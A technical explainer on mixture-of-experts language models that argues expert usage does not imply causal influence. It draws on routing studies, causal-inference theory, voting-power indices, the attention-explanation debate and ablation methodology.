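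Without any balancing penalty, the model found roughly the right number of experts by itself. When the clusters were equally common, the effective number (based on the Herfindahl index) was 6.09. When some clusters were more common than others, the correct value was 3.79 and the model reached 3.82. Candocia and colleagues then added a penalty for uneven usage and varied its strength:

| Penalty strength | Effective number, equal clusters | Effective number, unequal clusters | Successful runs |
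|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.09 | 3.82 | 100% and 85% |
| 0.1 | about 7.0 | about 5.4 | 100% and 85% |
| 0.4 or more | higher still | higher still | 25–45% |

As the penalty grew, usage became more even, but the success rate stayed the same at first and then fell sharply. This happened even when the clusters were equally common. Candocia and colleagues conclude that higher utilisation is "not a proxy for better training". The balanced models were also harder to shrink. Models trained without the penalty lost no accuracy when cut to about six experts, but the strongly balanced models needed nearly all 16.

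These models are tiny, and each run was limited to 10,000 training steps, so the penalty may have slowed learning instead of preventing it. There are also practical reasons to balance module use in large language models, and Muennighoff and colleagues saw severe collapse without balancing. But the result shows that a high effective number doesn't always indicate quality.

### The Standing Committee study

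*The Illusion of Specialization* makes the broadest claim about usage in large language models, that a small group of routed experts receives most of the routing weight whatever the subject. It calls this group the Standing Committee. The researchers tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. They grouped the subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics, humanities, and business and law.

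For each layer and domain, they averaged the router's weights over the questions and ranked the experts. An expert became a candidate if it was among the top k in more than 80% of the domains, or at least eight of nine. They then compared the candidates, favoring a high average rank and a stable rank. A candidate joined the committee unless another was better on one of these criteria and at least as good on the other.

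The table gives the results next to the Gini coefficient of a layer that always uses the same k experts equally, 1 − k/E.

| Model | Gini | Gini for a fixed group of k | Mean Jaccard similarity between domains | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.896 | 0.875 | 0.87 | 1–3 | 15–44% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.921 | 0.906 | 0.87 | 1–4 | 20–71% |
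| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.87 | 1–5 | 14–67% |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.87 means that two domains typically share seven or eight of their top eight experts. But the committees receive more than half of the routing weight in only 15 of the 90 layers, and in none of OLMoE's 16.

The Gini values also don't support the study's inference that larger pools of experts amplify dominance. The inference rests on Qwen3 having both the most experts and the highest Gini, but the ranking of the models follows from their sizes. Each model's Gini is just above the value it would have for a fixed group of k experts, and Qwen3's is the closest to that value. The Gini values do suggest that, wherever the researchers measured, nearly all the weight went to the same k experts, with little difference between them. The committees' shares are consistent with this. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a committee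 of four receives 70.5% of the weight, close to the 66.7% that any four of six equally weighted experts would receive.

High overlap between domains does not require strong concentration either. Suppose that in every domain, eight of OLMoE's 64 experts each ran on 14% of tokens and the others each ran on 12.3%. With enough text, the same eight would be the most used in every domain and the Jaccard similarity would be 1, but they would receive only 14% of all selections.

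### Where the concentration comes from

One possible explanation is that, by default, the researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, such as a request for the answer. If these prompts did, the router would have received much the same token in all nine domains, and similar routing would be unsurprising, especially in the first layers, where the vector at a position still consists largely of the token itself. The researchers also found committees in those layers and took them as a sign of early centralisation.

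Measurements over all tokens show much less concentration. *The Illusion of Specialization* describes 6 to 12% of Qwen3's experts as active, or about 8 to 15 of the 128 in a layer. Bar Joseph and colleagues ran the base version of the same model on talks and other ordinary text and found usage equivalent to 32 to 45 equally used experts. Qwen3's whole-batch balancing penalty is consistent with this, because it lets the router favour a few experts at one kind of position as long as it uses the others elsewhere.

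The study does include some evidence from other positions. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" tend to go to the same committee members in several domains. The study interprets this as a division of labour, with the committee handling reasoning and grammar. But a router that mostly responded to the identity of the token would also send "the" to the same experts in every domain, so the observation is also compatible with experts that specialise in particular words.

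The study's scores are also inconsistent. It defines an expert's score as its average router probability, so the scores within a layer have to add up to 1. But the scores of the six experts it lists for layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite add up to 4.3, and four of them are between 0.78 and 0.88. The scores could be selection rates, which would add up to 6 across the layer. In that case the other 58 experts would receive 28% of the selections, and the layer's Gini could not exceed about 0.87, but the lowest Gini the study reports for any layer of this model is 0.909. Two tables also disagree about the committee of layer 19, with expert 17 listed in one and expert 47 in the other. It is hard to say how concentrated the routing was without knowing which quantity each figure is based on.

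The committees also change with the number of experts the layer runs per token. When the researchers made OLMoE select six experts instead of its usual eight, 39% of the original committee members remained. With four experts the figure was 17%, and with 12 or 16 it was below 30%.

A replication on web text, which has no shared final instruction, best addresses the concern about prompt endings. The researchers sorted 1,000 passages in ten languages into four language groups and repeated the analysis on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They again found committees of one to four experts, which received 12 to 66% of the routing weight in the 14 layers they report. Small leading groups are therefore not limited to multiple-choice questions.

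However, the committees for web text and for MMLU have mostly different members. Of those 14 layers, the two committees share one expert in eight and none in six. Eight of the 32 MMLU members therefore reappear, where chance alone would give about one, so some experts do lead on both kinds of text. But the other three quarters of the MMLU members do not reappear, so these are hardly standing committees.

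### The masking test

Routing figures alone cannot show that the committee matters, so the researchers also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite with the committee disabled in one layer at a time, for 11 layers. They set the committee's routing weights in that layer to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and had the model answer MMLU questions. The unaltered model answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave no answer to 3%.

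| Masked layer | Committee members | Committee's share of weight | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 3 | 52% | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 3 | 4 | 66% | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 24% | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 19 | 4 | 71% | 7% | 56% | 37% |
| 26 | 2 | 35% | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The damage is large in all 11 layers. Even in layer 10, where the committee is a single expert with about a quarter of the weight, accuracy falls to 9%. The damage tends to grow with depth and is only weakly related to the committee's share of the weight.

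It is less clear what the model lost. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would get a quarter right. With layer 26 masked, the model answered 62% of the questions, and only about one in 20 of those answers was correct. A model that had lost only factual knowledge would do better by guessing. The masking may have disrupted the format of the answers or pushed the model towards particular wrong options. Rescaling may also have contributed, because it makes the remaining experts' outputs larger. In layer 19, where the committee held 71% of the weight, the remaining experts' gate weights would more than triple.

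The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison. The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically mask random experts, or similarly used experts outside the committee. Su and colleagues did remove random experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, and perplexity barely changed. Without such a control in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the test cannot separate the importance of the committee from the effect of masking any heavily used expert.

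Skewed usage also does not show that the remaining experts are unimportant. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, found highly skewed usage in the models they studied, yet performance dropped by more than 10% when they kept only the top 75% of experts.

Expert 47 in layer 11 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite would have been a suitable control. Its score of 0.86 is close to the 0.90 to 0.93 of the layer's three committee members, but it missed the committee because it was among the top six in only seven of the nine domains. Masking expert 47 and a committee member separately would have tested whether membership matters beyond usage.

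## What causal influence means, and why usage does not imply it

Influence is a comparison between two runs of a network on the same input. In one run the network works normally, and in the other a researcher has changed a module. The module's influence on input x is the difference in some chosen outcome Y, such as the loss:

influence = Y(altered network, x) − Y(original network, x).

If the loss is 0.3 nats higher without the module, the module was lowering it by 0.3 nats on that input.

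### What a measurement of influence has to specify

A module's influence can vary widely depending on how the researcher sets up the comparison. Suppose a network chooses between two answers and scores the correct one 3 points higher, so the softmax gives it a probability of 0.95. Module M contributes 2 of those 3 points on this input, compared with 1.5 points on an average input.

| What the researcher does | Rise in loss (nats) | KL divergence (nats) | Does the preferred answer change? |
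|---|---|---|---|
| Removes M's output; later layers stay as they were | 0.26 | 0.17 | No |
| Removes M's output; a later layer responds by adding 0.5 points | 0.15 | 0.08 | No |
| Replaces M's output with its average | 0.03 | 0.007 | No |

The choice of replacement value makes the largest difference in this example. Removing M sets its contribution to zero, a value M may never produce in normal operation. Substituting the average keeps M's usual contribution and removes only what was specific to this input.

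A researcher also has to decide whether later layers may respond to M's removal. Letting them respond shows the full effect of removing M, while holding them at their original outputs isolates what M adds directly.

The choice of outcome matters just as much. If the outcome is the preferred answer, M has no influence in any of the three rows. Other common outcomes are test scores and single behaviours, such as whether a model refuses a request.

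Finally, influence depends on the inputs. If the scores were the same but the other answer were correct, removing M would lower the loss by 1.7 nats. M's average influence therefore depends on how often the network is right on the chosen inputs.

### Necessity, sufficiency and sensitivity

A module is necessary for a behaviour if removing it ends the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour continues when the researcher removes all the others. M is sufficient for the correct answer because its 2 points are enough by themselves, but it is not necessary because the other modules supply another point. In a network where two modules add 2 points each and a fixed offset subtracts 3, the correct answer leads by 1 point. Removing either module puts the correct answer 1 point behind, so each module is necessary but not sufficient.

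Sensitivity is the rate at which the outcome changes when the module's output changes very slightly. Researchers like it because one backward pass gives the sensitivity to every module. But it can poorly predict the effect of removing a module. In the example, the loss at first rises by 0.047 nats for each point removed from M's output, which suggests that removing both points would raise it by 0.09 nats. Removing them actually raises it by 0.26 nats, because the loss climbs faster as the gap between the answers shrinks.

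The error is worst when the network is very confident. If one module alone supplied a 10-point lead, the sensitivity would be only 0.00005 nats per point, yet removing the module would cut the probability of the correct answer from nearly 1 to 0.5.

### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl is the best-known advocate of a strict separation between observing a system and intervening on it. Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, arranges causal questions in a hierarchy of three levels:

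- Association concerns P(y | x), the probability of y when we observe x.
- Intervention concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when somebody sets x.
- Counterfactuals concern a single past case: what would have happened if x had been different, given what did happen?

No amount of data from a lower level can by itself answer a question at a higher one. Pearl's example is a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Its sales records show what customers did when the price was high before, but the price may have been high then because market conditions were different.

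The same problem arises with experts. Suppose the router sends rare names to one expert, and the average loss is 4 nats on those tokens and 2 nats on all others. If removing the expert raises the loss on its tokens from 4 to 5 nats, the expert was improving those predictions, even though its use is correlated with higher loss. The correlation arises because the difficulty of a token affects both the router's choice and the loss.

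Neural networks are unusually easy to experiment on. Pearl points out that nobody can rerun a drug trial on the same patients without the drug, so even experiments leave counterfactual questions open. With a network, a researcher can remove one module, rerun the same text, and see what would have happened at the same token. Collecting usage statistics involves no such reruns. Engmann and colleagues describe choosing which experts to delete based on routing statistics as an unsupported step from Pearl's first level to the second.

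### Requirements for a measure of causal strength

Even with interventions available, there are many ways to turn their results into a number. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, proposed five requirements for a good measure, although they do not claim that every reasonable measure must meet them. They describe a system as a diagram of variables in which an arrow runs from X to Y if changing X affects Y while all other variables stay fixed. Put informally, the requirements are:

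- If some arrows have zero strength, the diagram without them must still fit the data.
- If X is the only cause of Y and nothing else links them, the strength of the arrow is the mutual information between X and Y.
- The strength depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on how those causes vary together.
- The strength is at least the mutual information that X and Y still share once Y's other direct causes are known.
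- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every part of the set.

The first requirement rules out a popular measure, the average causal effect, which is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)). Let X and Z be fair coins, and let Y be 1 when they differ. Y is 1 half the time whether we set X to 1 or 0, so the average effect is zero, even though changing X always changes Y for any given Z.

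Janzing and colleagues instead cut the arrow from X to Y, feed Y a random value drawn from X's distribution, and measure the arrow's strength as the KL divergence between the original and altered joint distributions. In the coin example, X and Z originally determine Y completely, but after the cut Y is a fair coin toss whatever their values, so the strength is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

Like the average causal effect, the average change in loss can be zero even when a module affects the output. This happens if removing the module raises the loss by 0.5 nats on half the inputs and lowers it by 0.5 nats on the rest. The KL divergence between the output distributions with and without the module is never negative, so effects on different inputs cannot cancel in its average.

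The paper also distinguishes between factual and potential influence, which matters for modules that rarely run. Suppose a switch is on for 1% of inputs and completely determines Y. The mutual information between the switch and Y is only 0.056 nats, because the switch is nearly always off. The channel capacity, which is the highest mutual information any pattern of switching could produce, is 0.69 nats. Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information because sparse data make the effects of rare values hard to estimate. That is sensible for describing a system's ordinary behaviour, but someone looking for a hidden switch would want the capacity.

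The requirements allow several arrows to have a large combined strength even when each has none individually. For example, if Y is the majority of three copies of one signal, cutting any one copy changes nothing because the other two still agree, but cutting all three disconnects Y from the signal. These strengths therefore cannot serve as shares of a total. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) accepts that the measure meets all the requirements but finds that it does not divide causal influence among the causes.

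### Effect per use and total influence

In the four-module example, a module's total influence equals its usage times its effect per use. This formula assumes that removing the module changes nothing on inputs where it does not run.

Total influence suits an engineer who wants to delete modules without harming average performance, while effect per use is better for finding a module that controls something rare. The same choice comes up when engineers score experts by the size of their outputs. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich et al., 2025) scores an expert by combining its gate weight with the size of its output and averaging only over tokens where the expert runs, so rare selection does not lower the score. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method, EASY-EP, which sums gate-weighted output sizes and so favours experts that run often. Neither score measures influence in the sense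 used here, because neither includes the effect on the model's predictions.

In a language model, the formula depends on what counts as an input. An expert runs at particular token positions, but attention carries its effects to later positions, so removing the expert throughout a text can change the loss at tokens where it never ran. One solution is to remove it at a single position and add up the changes in loss there and at all later positions. Engmann and colleagues also remove an expert at a single position, but they record the loss only there, so their measure omits effects on later tokens.

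The formula also holds if we treat a whole text as one input, but it then becomes almost uninformative. An expert with an independent 5% chance of running on each token would go unused in only about one in 28,000 texts of 200 tokens. Its usage rate per text would be practically 100%, so its effect per use and total influence would be practically the same.

Rerouting causes a different problem. Take again the router that gives four experts probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, runs the top two, and rescales their weights to 0.73 and 0.27. "Removing expert 2" could then mean three things:

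| Intervention | Layer output afterwards |
|---|---|
| Remove its output and change nothing else | 0.73 E₁ |
| Remove it and rescale the remaining weight | 1.00 E₁ |
| Remove it and let the next expert run instead | 0.88 E₁ + 0.12 E₃ |

Lasby and colleagues analyse the last case because it occurs when an engineer deletes an expert from a finished model. They split the resulting error into a substitution part, from the new expert's output, and a part from the rescaled weights, and find that substitution usually dominates. The measured effect therefore depends heavily on how much expert 2 differs from expert 3. If the two computed nearly the same thing, the effect could be small even though expert 2 contributed a lot.

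Deleting an expert can affect tokens on which it did not run. If the model uses the softmax probabilities as gate weights without rescaling them, and a researcher deletes expert 3 before the softmax, the weights of experts 1 and 2 rise from 0.64 and 0.24 to 0.71 and 0.26. The layer's output changes even though expert 3 was inactive on this token, so total influence no longer equals usage times effect per use.

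Effects per use are also hard to compare between experts, because each expert's average is taken over different tokens. An expert that receives mostly difficult tokens may have a large effect per use only because predictions on those tokens are easy to disturb. Comparing experts that are active on the same token, as Engmann and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

### Votes and voting power

Political scientists face a similar problem with weighted voting, because a member's number of votes can be a poor guide to its power. *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie, 2011) gives an example in which three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a measure needs 51 to pass. The winning groups are the first two members, the first and third, and all three together. A member is critical in a winning group if the group would lose without it. The first member is critical in three groups and the other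 two in one each, so the member with 1 vote has as much power as the member with 49.

The Banzhaf index divides each member's count by the total, which gives 60%, 20% and 20%. Small changes in the votes can change the index a great deal:

| Votes (51 needed) | Leader's share of votes | Leader's Banzhaf index | Leader's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 30 | 40% | 33% | Largest share only |
| 50, 49, 1 | 50% | 60% | Veto |
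| 51, 48, 1 | 51% | 100% | Sole control |

In the first body, any two members can pass a measure, so the leader's extra votes give it no extra power. In the second, the leader has a veto, which Lumen Learning's *Weighted Voting* describes as the ability to block a proposal but not pass one alone. In the third, the leader alone decides every outcome.

"Dominance" in a neural network could mean, among other things, a veto or sole control. A module has a veto over a behaviour if it is necessary for that behaviour, and sole control if it is also sufficient. The three Qwen3 experts whose removal ruined the model's text are closer to having a veto, because they are necessary for the text but could not produce it alone.

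Luxembourg is the standard example of a member with a vote but no power. In the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community from 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A measure needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg could change the outcome only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

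Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, define a member's power as the probability that its vote decides the outcome when every member votes by tossing a coin. That probability is 5/16 for France, 3/16 for Belgium and 0 for Luxembourg. Luxembourg is still on the winning side in 32 of the 64 possible combinations of votes, which they attribute to luck. Usage can mislead in the same way, because a module may run whenever the network is right without helping it to be right.

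Luxembourg had no power under the simple 12-vote rule, but the same single vote could give it some under other voting arrangements. According to *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018), the simple rule applied only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission. Other weighted votes also required the support of four of the six countries. Luxembourg was then decisive in one case, when the three large countries were in favour and Belgium and the Netherlands were against, and its power was 1/32. The paper also considers the simple rule with Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg first holding a majority vote among themselves and then voting together. Luxembourg's power would then have been 3/16, the same as Belgium's.

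Felsenthal and Machover warn against adding these powers up. The separate powers of France, Germany and Belgium sum to 0.8125, but if the three always voted together, their joint power would be 0.75. Similarly, the separate influences of several modules need not sum to their joint influence.

Felsenthal and Machover call their voting measure a priori because it depends only on the rules and ignores how members actually vote. It treats every pattern of votes as equally likely, as if members tossed coins. A network's inputs, however, make some combinations of module outputs common and others impossible, so measuring influence in a trained network requires real inputs.

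### From usage to influence, premise by premise

Concluding that the most used module has the most influence requires six further assumptions. A counterexample to any of them shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from usage alone. Usage may still predict influence well in a particular model, but only measurement can establish that.

The most basic assumption, that every use contributes equally, fails for the "zero expert" in *MoE++* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). This expert always outputs a vector of zeros, so that easy tokens such as commas can use less computation. The router can select it and give it a gate weight, and it takes up one of the k places. But removing its output changes nothing, so its influence is exactly zero however often it runs.

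LongCat-Flash, a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan, uses a related design. Each layer has 512 ordinary experts and 256 "zero-computation" experts, and the router selects 12 for each token. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), an average of about 8 of the 12 are ordinary experts. The average expert of either type is therefore selected for about 1.6% of tokens, so selection counts can't be used to distinguish the experts that perform computation from those that don't.

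LongCat-Flash's 256 zero-computation experts do affect the layer's output. Each returns its input unchanged, and the layer multiplies that vector by the expert's gate weight and adds it to the sum. Because all 256 return the same vector, the output depends only on their total gate weight, however it is divided among them.

Inferring influence from usage also requires that contributions don't cancel. Suppose one expert adds 2 points to a token's score and another subtracts 1.9, and both run on every input. Each has a large influence alone, but removing both changes the score by only 0.1, so their combined usage would wrongly suggest that the pair dominates. Contributions can also cancel across inputs, as when a module helps on half of them and does equal harm on the other half.

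A module's contributions must also change the model's output probabilities to influence the loss. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a module that raised every token's score by 10 would leave all the probabilities unchanged. It would have no influence on the loss despite its large output. Less extreme cases occur when a module changes a part of the residual stream that later layers barely respond to.

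Usage also does not imply causal influence when modules can substitute for each other. If a network takes the majority vote of three copies of a signal, it uses every copy on every input, yet removing any one of them has no effect on the output.

Averages can also hide a module's influence on the inputs that matter most. Suppose an expert runs on one token in 10,000, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 7 nats. The average loss rises by 0.0007 nats, which an ordinary test would probably miss. But if those tokens are where the model starts to refuse or comply with a dangerous request, the expert may control a behaviour that its developers care about a great deal, even though its usage and its effect on average loss are both small.

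The last assumption is that usage reflects what the network learned about the usefulness of its modules, and load balancing undermines this by making usage itself a training target. In LongCat-Flash, the bias on each ordinary expert changes after every training step by

Δb = μ × (target share − actual share),

where μ sets the speed of the adjustment. The target is the same for all ordinary experts, 8/12 × 1/512, or 0.13% of selections. If an expert becomes more useful and the router starts to favour it, its bias falls until its usage is back near the target.

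Designers also choose what share of selections the zero-computation experts receive. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* notes that the model tends to use these experts too little without explicit control. They receive a third of selections because the designers chose that figure. Jin and colleagues control the split with a setting called τ in the balancing loss. In a layer with 16 ordinary and 4 zero-computation experts, lowering τ from 0.75 to 0.25 would cut the ordinary experts' intended share of selections from 75% to 50%.

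Balancing also makes usage less informative about total influence. If the most used expert runs only twice as often as the least used, but effects per use differ by a factor of 100, the ranking by total influence will mostly follow effect per use. When balancing applies to a whole batch, as in Qwen3, an expert's usage on a particular subject can be more informative than its overall usage.

### Attention weights, an earlier case

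Researchers had a similar argument about attention weights in 2019. For each position, an attention layer averages the vectors of the tokens it draws on, using weights that sum to one. Many people took a high weight as a sign that the token was important to the model's decision. Jain and Wallace tested this interpretation on text classification and question answering, and concluded that attention is not explanation.

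"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and one on leaving the word out. The attention weights correlated only weakly with either measure, although the other two correlated well with each other. A second experiment looked for different attention weights that would leave a trained model's predictions almost unchanged. It often found some, both by shuffling the weights and by searching for the set that differed most from the original.

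Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, called the first experiment convincing but objected to the second. They argued that a trained model computes its attention weights together with everything else, so replacing the weights by hand produces a combination the model would never produce. They also considered the test too easy to pass. An average film review in one dataset has 179 tokens, and the model reduces them to a single number, so many different weightings will give the same result. They added that finding another possible explanation does not make the first one wrong.

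They then ran their own tests on recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. They first retrained the models with uniform attention, which gives every word the same weight. Next, they used the original models' attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word without its context. For comparison, they guided the same simple network with uniform weights, and with weights from "adversarial" models, which they had trained to match the original predictions using different attention. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

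| Dataset | Original model | Retrained with uniform attention | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, original weights | Simple network, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia records | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

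The original weights helped the simple network on all four datasets, which is good evidence that they are not arbitrary. The adversarial weights did much worse on three of the datasets but just as well as the original weights on the anemia records.

On two sets of news articles, uniform attention lowered the score by less than 0.01, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those datasets because attention was hardly needed there. This test shows whether a model can learn the task without attention, but not how much the original model relied on attention, because retraining lets the rest of the network adapt.

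The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest, because attention weights can contain useful information about which words matter and still poorly predict what happens when a researcher removes a word. Whether usage implies influence depends on that prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter did not overturn Jain and Wallace's result about it.

Later work improved the predictions by adding information that the weights leave out. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith removed words and observed how soon the model's decision changed. Combining each weight with its gradient predicted the important words better than the weight alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions another correction, by Kobayashi and colleagues, that accounts for the size of the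 vectors the weights multiply. For example, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds more to the result than a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 1.

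## Removing a module and measuring the damage

Ablation measures a module's influence by taking its output away. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the module, such as one expert or one attention head.
2. Choose the inputs, such as a thousand passages of ordinary text.
3. Choose the outcome, such as the loss or the KL divergence from the original model.
4. Choose what to put in place of the module's output.
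5. Run the network on the same inputs with and without the module, and subtract one outcome from the other.
6. Repeat the experiment with randomly chosen modules of the same kind and number.

The last step shows how much damage any removal of that size would do, which can be a lot. In *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) switched off half the experts in Granite-3.1-3B, a small IBM model. Perplexity rose from 7.89 to 113 when they chose the experts with the lowest activation scores, and to between 11,428 and 93,759 when they chose at random.

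The outcome measure also needs care, because it can hit a floor and hide differences in damage. When Cheng and colleagues switched off half of OLMoE's experts in three different ways, perplexity rose to 233, 799 and 16,073. Yet accuracy on MMLU was 24 to 26% each time, about what guessing gives, and the model solved none of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The three versions also failed in different ways, with one echoing the prompt, one repeating the same token and one stopping early.

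### Choosing a replacement

The simplest replacement for a module's output is zero. Researchers also use the module's mean output, or its output on another input picked at random. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a fourth option, the constant that least harms the network's performance.

A small example shows how much the choice of replacement matters. Suppose a module outputs a single number, and we measure the damage as the squared error that the replacement causes in a later result. In the first case, the module outputs 9 on half the inputs and 11 on the other half, and later layers use the number as it is. In the second, it outputs −1 or 1, and later layers use only its square.

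| Replacement | Error when the output is 9 or 11 | Error when the output is −1 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Value from another input | 2 | 0 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, replacing the output with zero does about a hundred times as much damage as replacing it with the mean. Both remove the information about whether the output was 9 or 11, but zero also removes the typical value of 10, which the later layers rely on. In the second case, the module's output gives the later layers no information, because both possible values have the same square. Replacing the output with zero or the mean still does damage, because the mean is 0, a value the module never produces.

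Li and Janson's constant, a*, is the value that minimises the average loss between the altered model's predictions and the original model's:

a* = the a that minimises the average of L(altered model with output a, original model).

One can use gradient descent, starting from the module's mean output, to search for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces the module's output. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the best constant, because a random replacement does the average damage of the constants it draws, and that average cannot be lower than the damage from the best one.

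### The off-distribution objection

Critics of ablation object that it puts the network into states that did not occur in training. Later layers were trained on the module's normal output and may malfunction when they receive something else. If they do, the measured damage exceeds what the module contributed.

Li and Janson divide the damage into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or respond in a way it never did in training. Only deletion reflects what the module was doing. Each replacement handles spoofing differently:

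- Zero does nothing to prevent it, unless the module's output is often near zero anyway.
- The mean has a typical size, but an average of several real outputs may resemble none of them.
- A value from another input is always one the module really produces, but it may contradict what other modules have computed about the current input.
- The best constant is the one that later layers tolerate best, although it need not be a value the module ever produces.

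Li and Janson compared these replacements for every attention head and feed-forward layer in GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 18% as much as the output from a random other input, and 33% as much as the mean. They argue that the extra damage from zeroing must be spoofing, because the constant contains no more information about the input than zero does. So on this task, most of the damage from zeroing a typical component did not come from losing what the component had computed.

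The choice of replacement also changes which components rank highest. Li and Janson's reference ranking came from replacing each component's output with its output on a matching sentence with different names, so that little else changed. The correlation with this reference was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for both the mean and a random other input, and 0.91 for the best constant. A claim that one module dominates is therefore stronger if the module ranks first under several replacements.

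*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activity outside its natural range. It separates harmless cases from "pernicious" ones by how the rest of the network responds. The two are hard to tell apart without knowing the right answer in advance. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) therefore takes real models and adds pathways that have no effect on ordinary prompts, so that researchers know which interventions mislead and can test methods for detecting them.

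The objection is weak when an engineer plans to delete a module permanently. The finished product will run in exactly the state that zero ablation creates, so the measurement should include any malfunctions in that state.

### Removing an expert from a routed layer

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the gate weights and the choice of experts can also change after a removal. Suppose a researcher removes expert j and the router selects the next-best expert, i, instead. With g for the original gate weights and g′ for the new ones, the layer's output before and after is

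y = g_j E_j + Σ g_k E_k

y′ = g′_i E_i + Σ g′_k E_k,

where both sums run over the selected experts that stay. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

y − y′ = [g_j E_j − g′_i E_i] + Σ (g_k − g′_k) E_k.

The part in brackets is the substitution error, which comes from exchanging one expert's output for another's. The remaining sum is the renormalisation error, which comes from the changed gate weights of the experts that stay. *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) gives the same split for any number of removed experts.

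Take again the router with probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, which runs two experts and rescales their gate weights to 0.73 and 0.27. The error from removing expert 2 depends on what happens next:

| After removing expert 2 | Error in the layer's output | Error if all experts computed the same E |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything else unchanged | 0.27 E₂ | 0.27 E |
| Rescale expert 1's weight to one | 0.27 E₂ − 0.27 E₁ | 0 |
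| Let expert 3 run instead | 0.27 E₂ − 0.12 E₃ − 0.15 E₁ | 0 |

Leaving everything else unchanged shows what expert 2 was adding. Rescaling shows how well the other selected experts would do at full strength without it. Letting expert 3 run shows what would happen if an engineer deleted expert 2, so the result depends partly on how well expert 3 replaces it. If all the experts computed the same thing, only the first option would produce any error.

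In the last row, 0.27 E₂ − 0.12 E₃ is the substitution error and −0.15 E₁ is the renormalisation error. Lasby and colleagues show that, because the substitute's gate weight cannot exceed that of the expert it replaces, the substitution error is at most g_j times the sum of the lengths of the two experts' outputs.

The renormalisation error depends on how much the remaining gate weights grow. Each grows by the factor S / (S − p_j + p_i), where S is the sum of the originally selected probabilities. The factor here is 0.88 / 0.73, or 1.21, but it is only 1.01 in a layer that selects eight experts with probabilities of 0.10 each and has a ninth at 0.09. This is why both Lasby and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues treat the error as small.

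They assume, however, that the model rescales its gate weights to sum to one during training. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite do not, so their selected gate weights add up to less than one. Cheng and colleagues compared four ways of switching off the same half of each model's experts, with these perplexities:

| Model | Gate weights in training | Intact | Rest unchanged | Survivors rescaled to one | Next experts run, gates recomputed by the model's own rule | Next experts run, original probabilities |
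|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Unscaled | 10.9 | 799 | 16,073 | 233 | 352 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Unscaled | 9.0 | 17.2 | 258,622 | 45.2 | 16.6 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | Rescaled | 7.9 | 113 | 74.0 | 44.3 | 10,302 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Rescaled | 8.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 112 |

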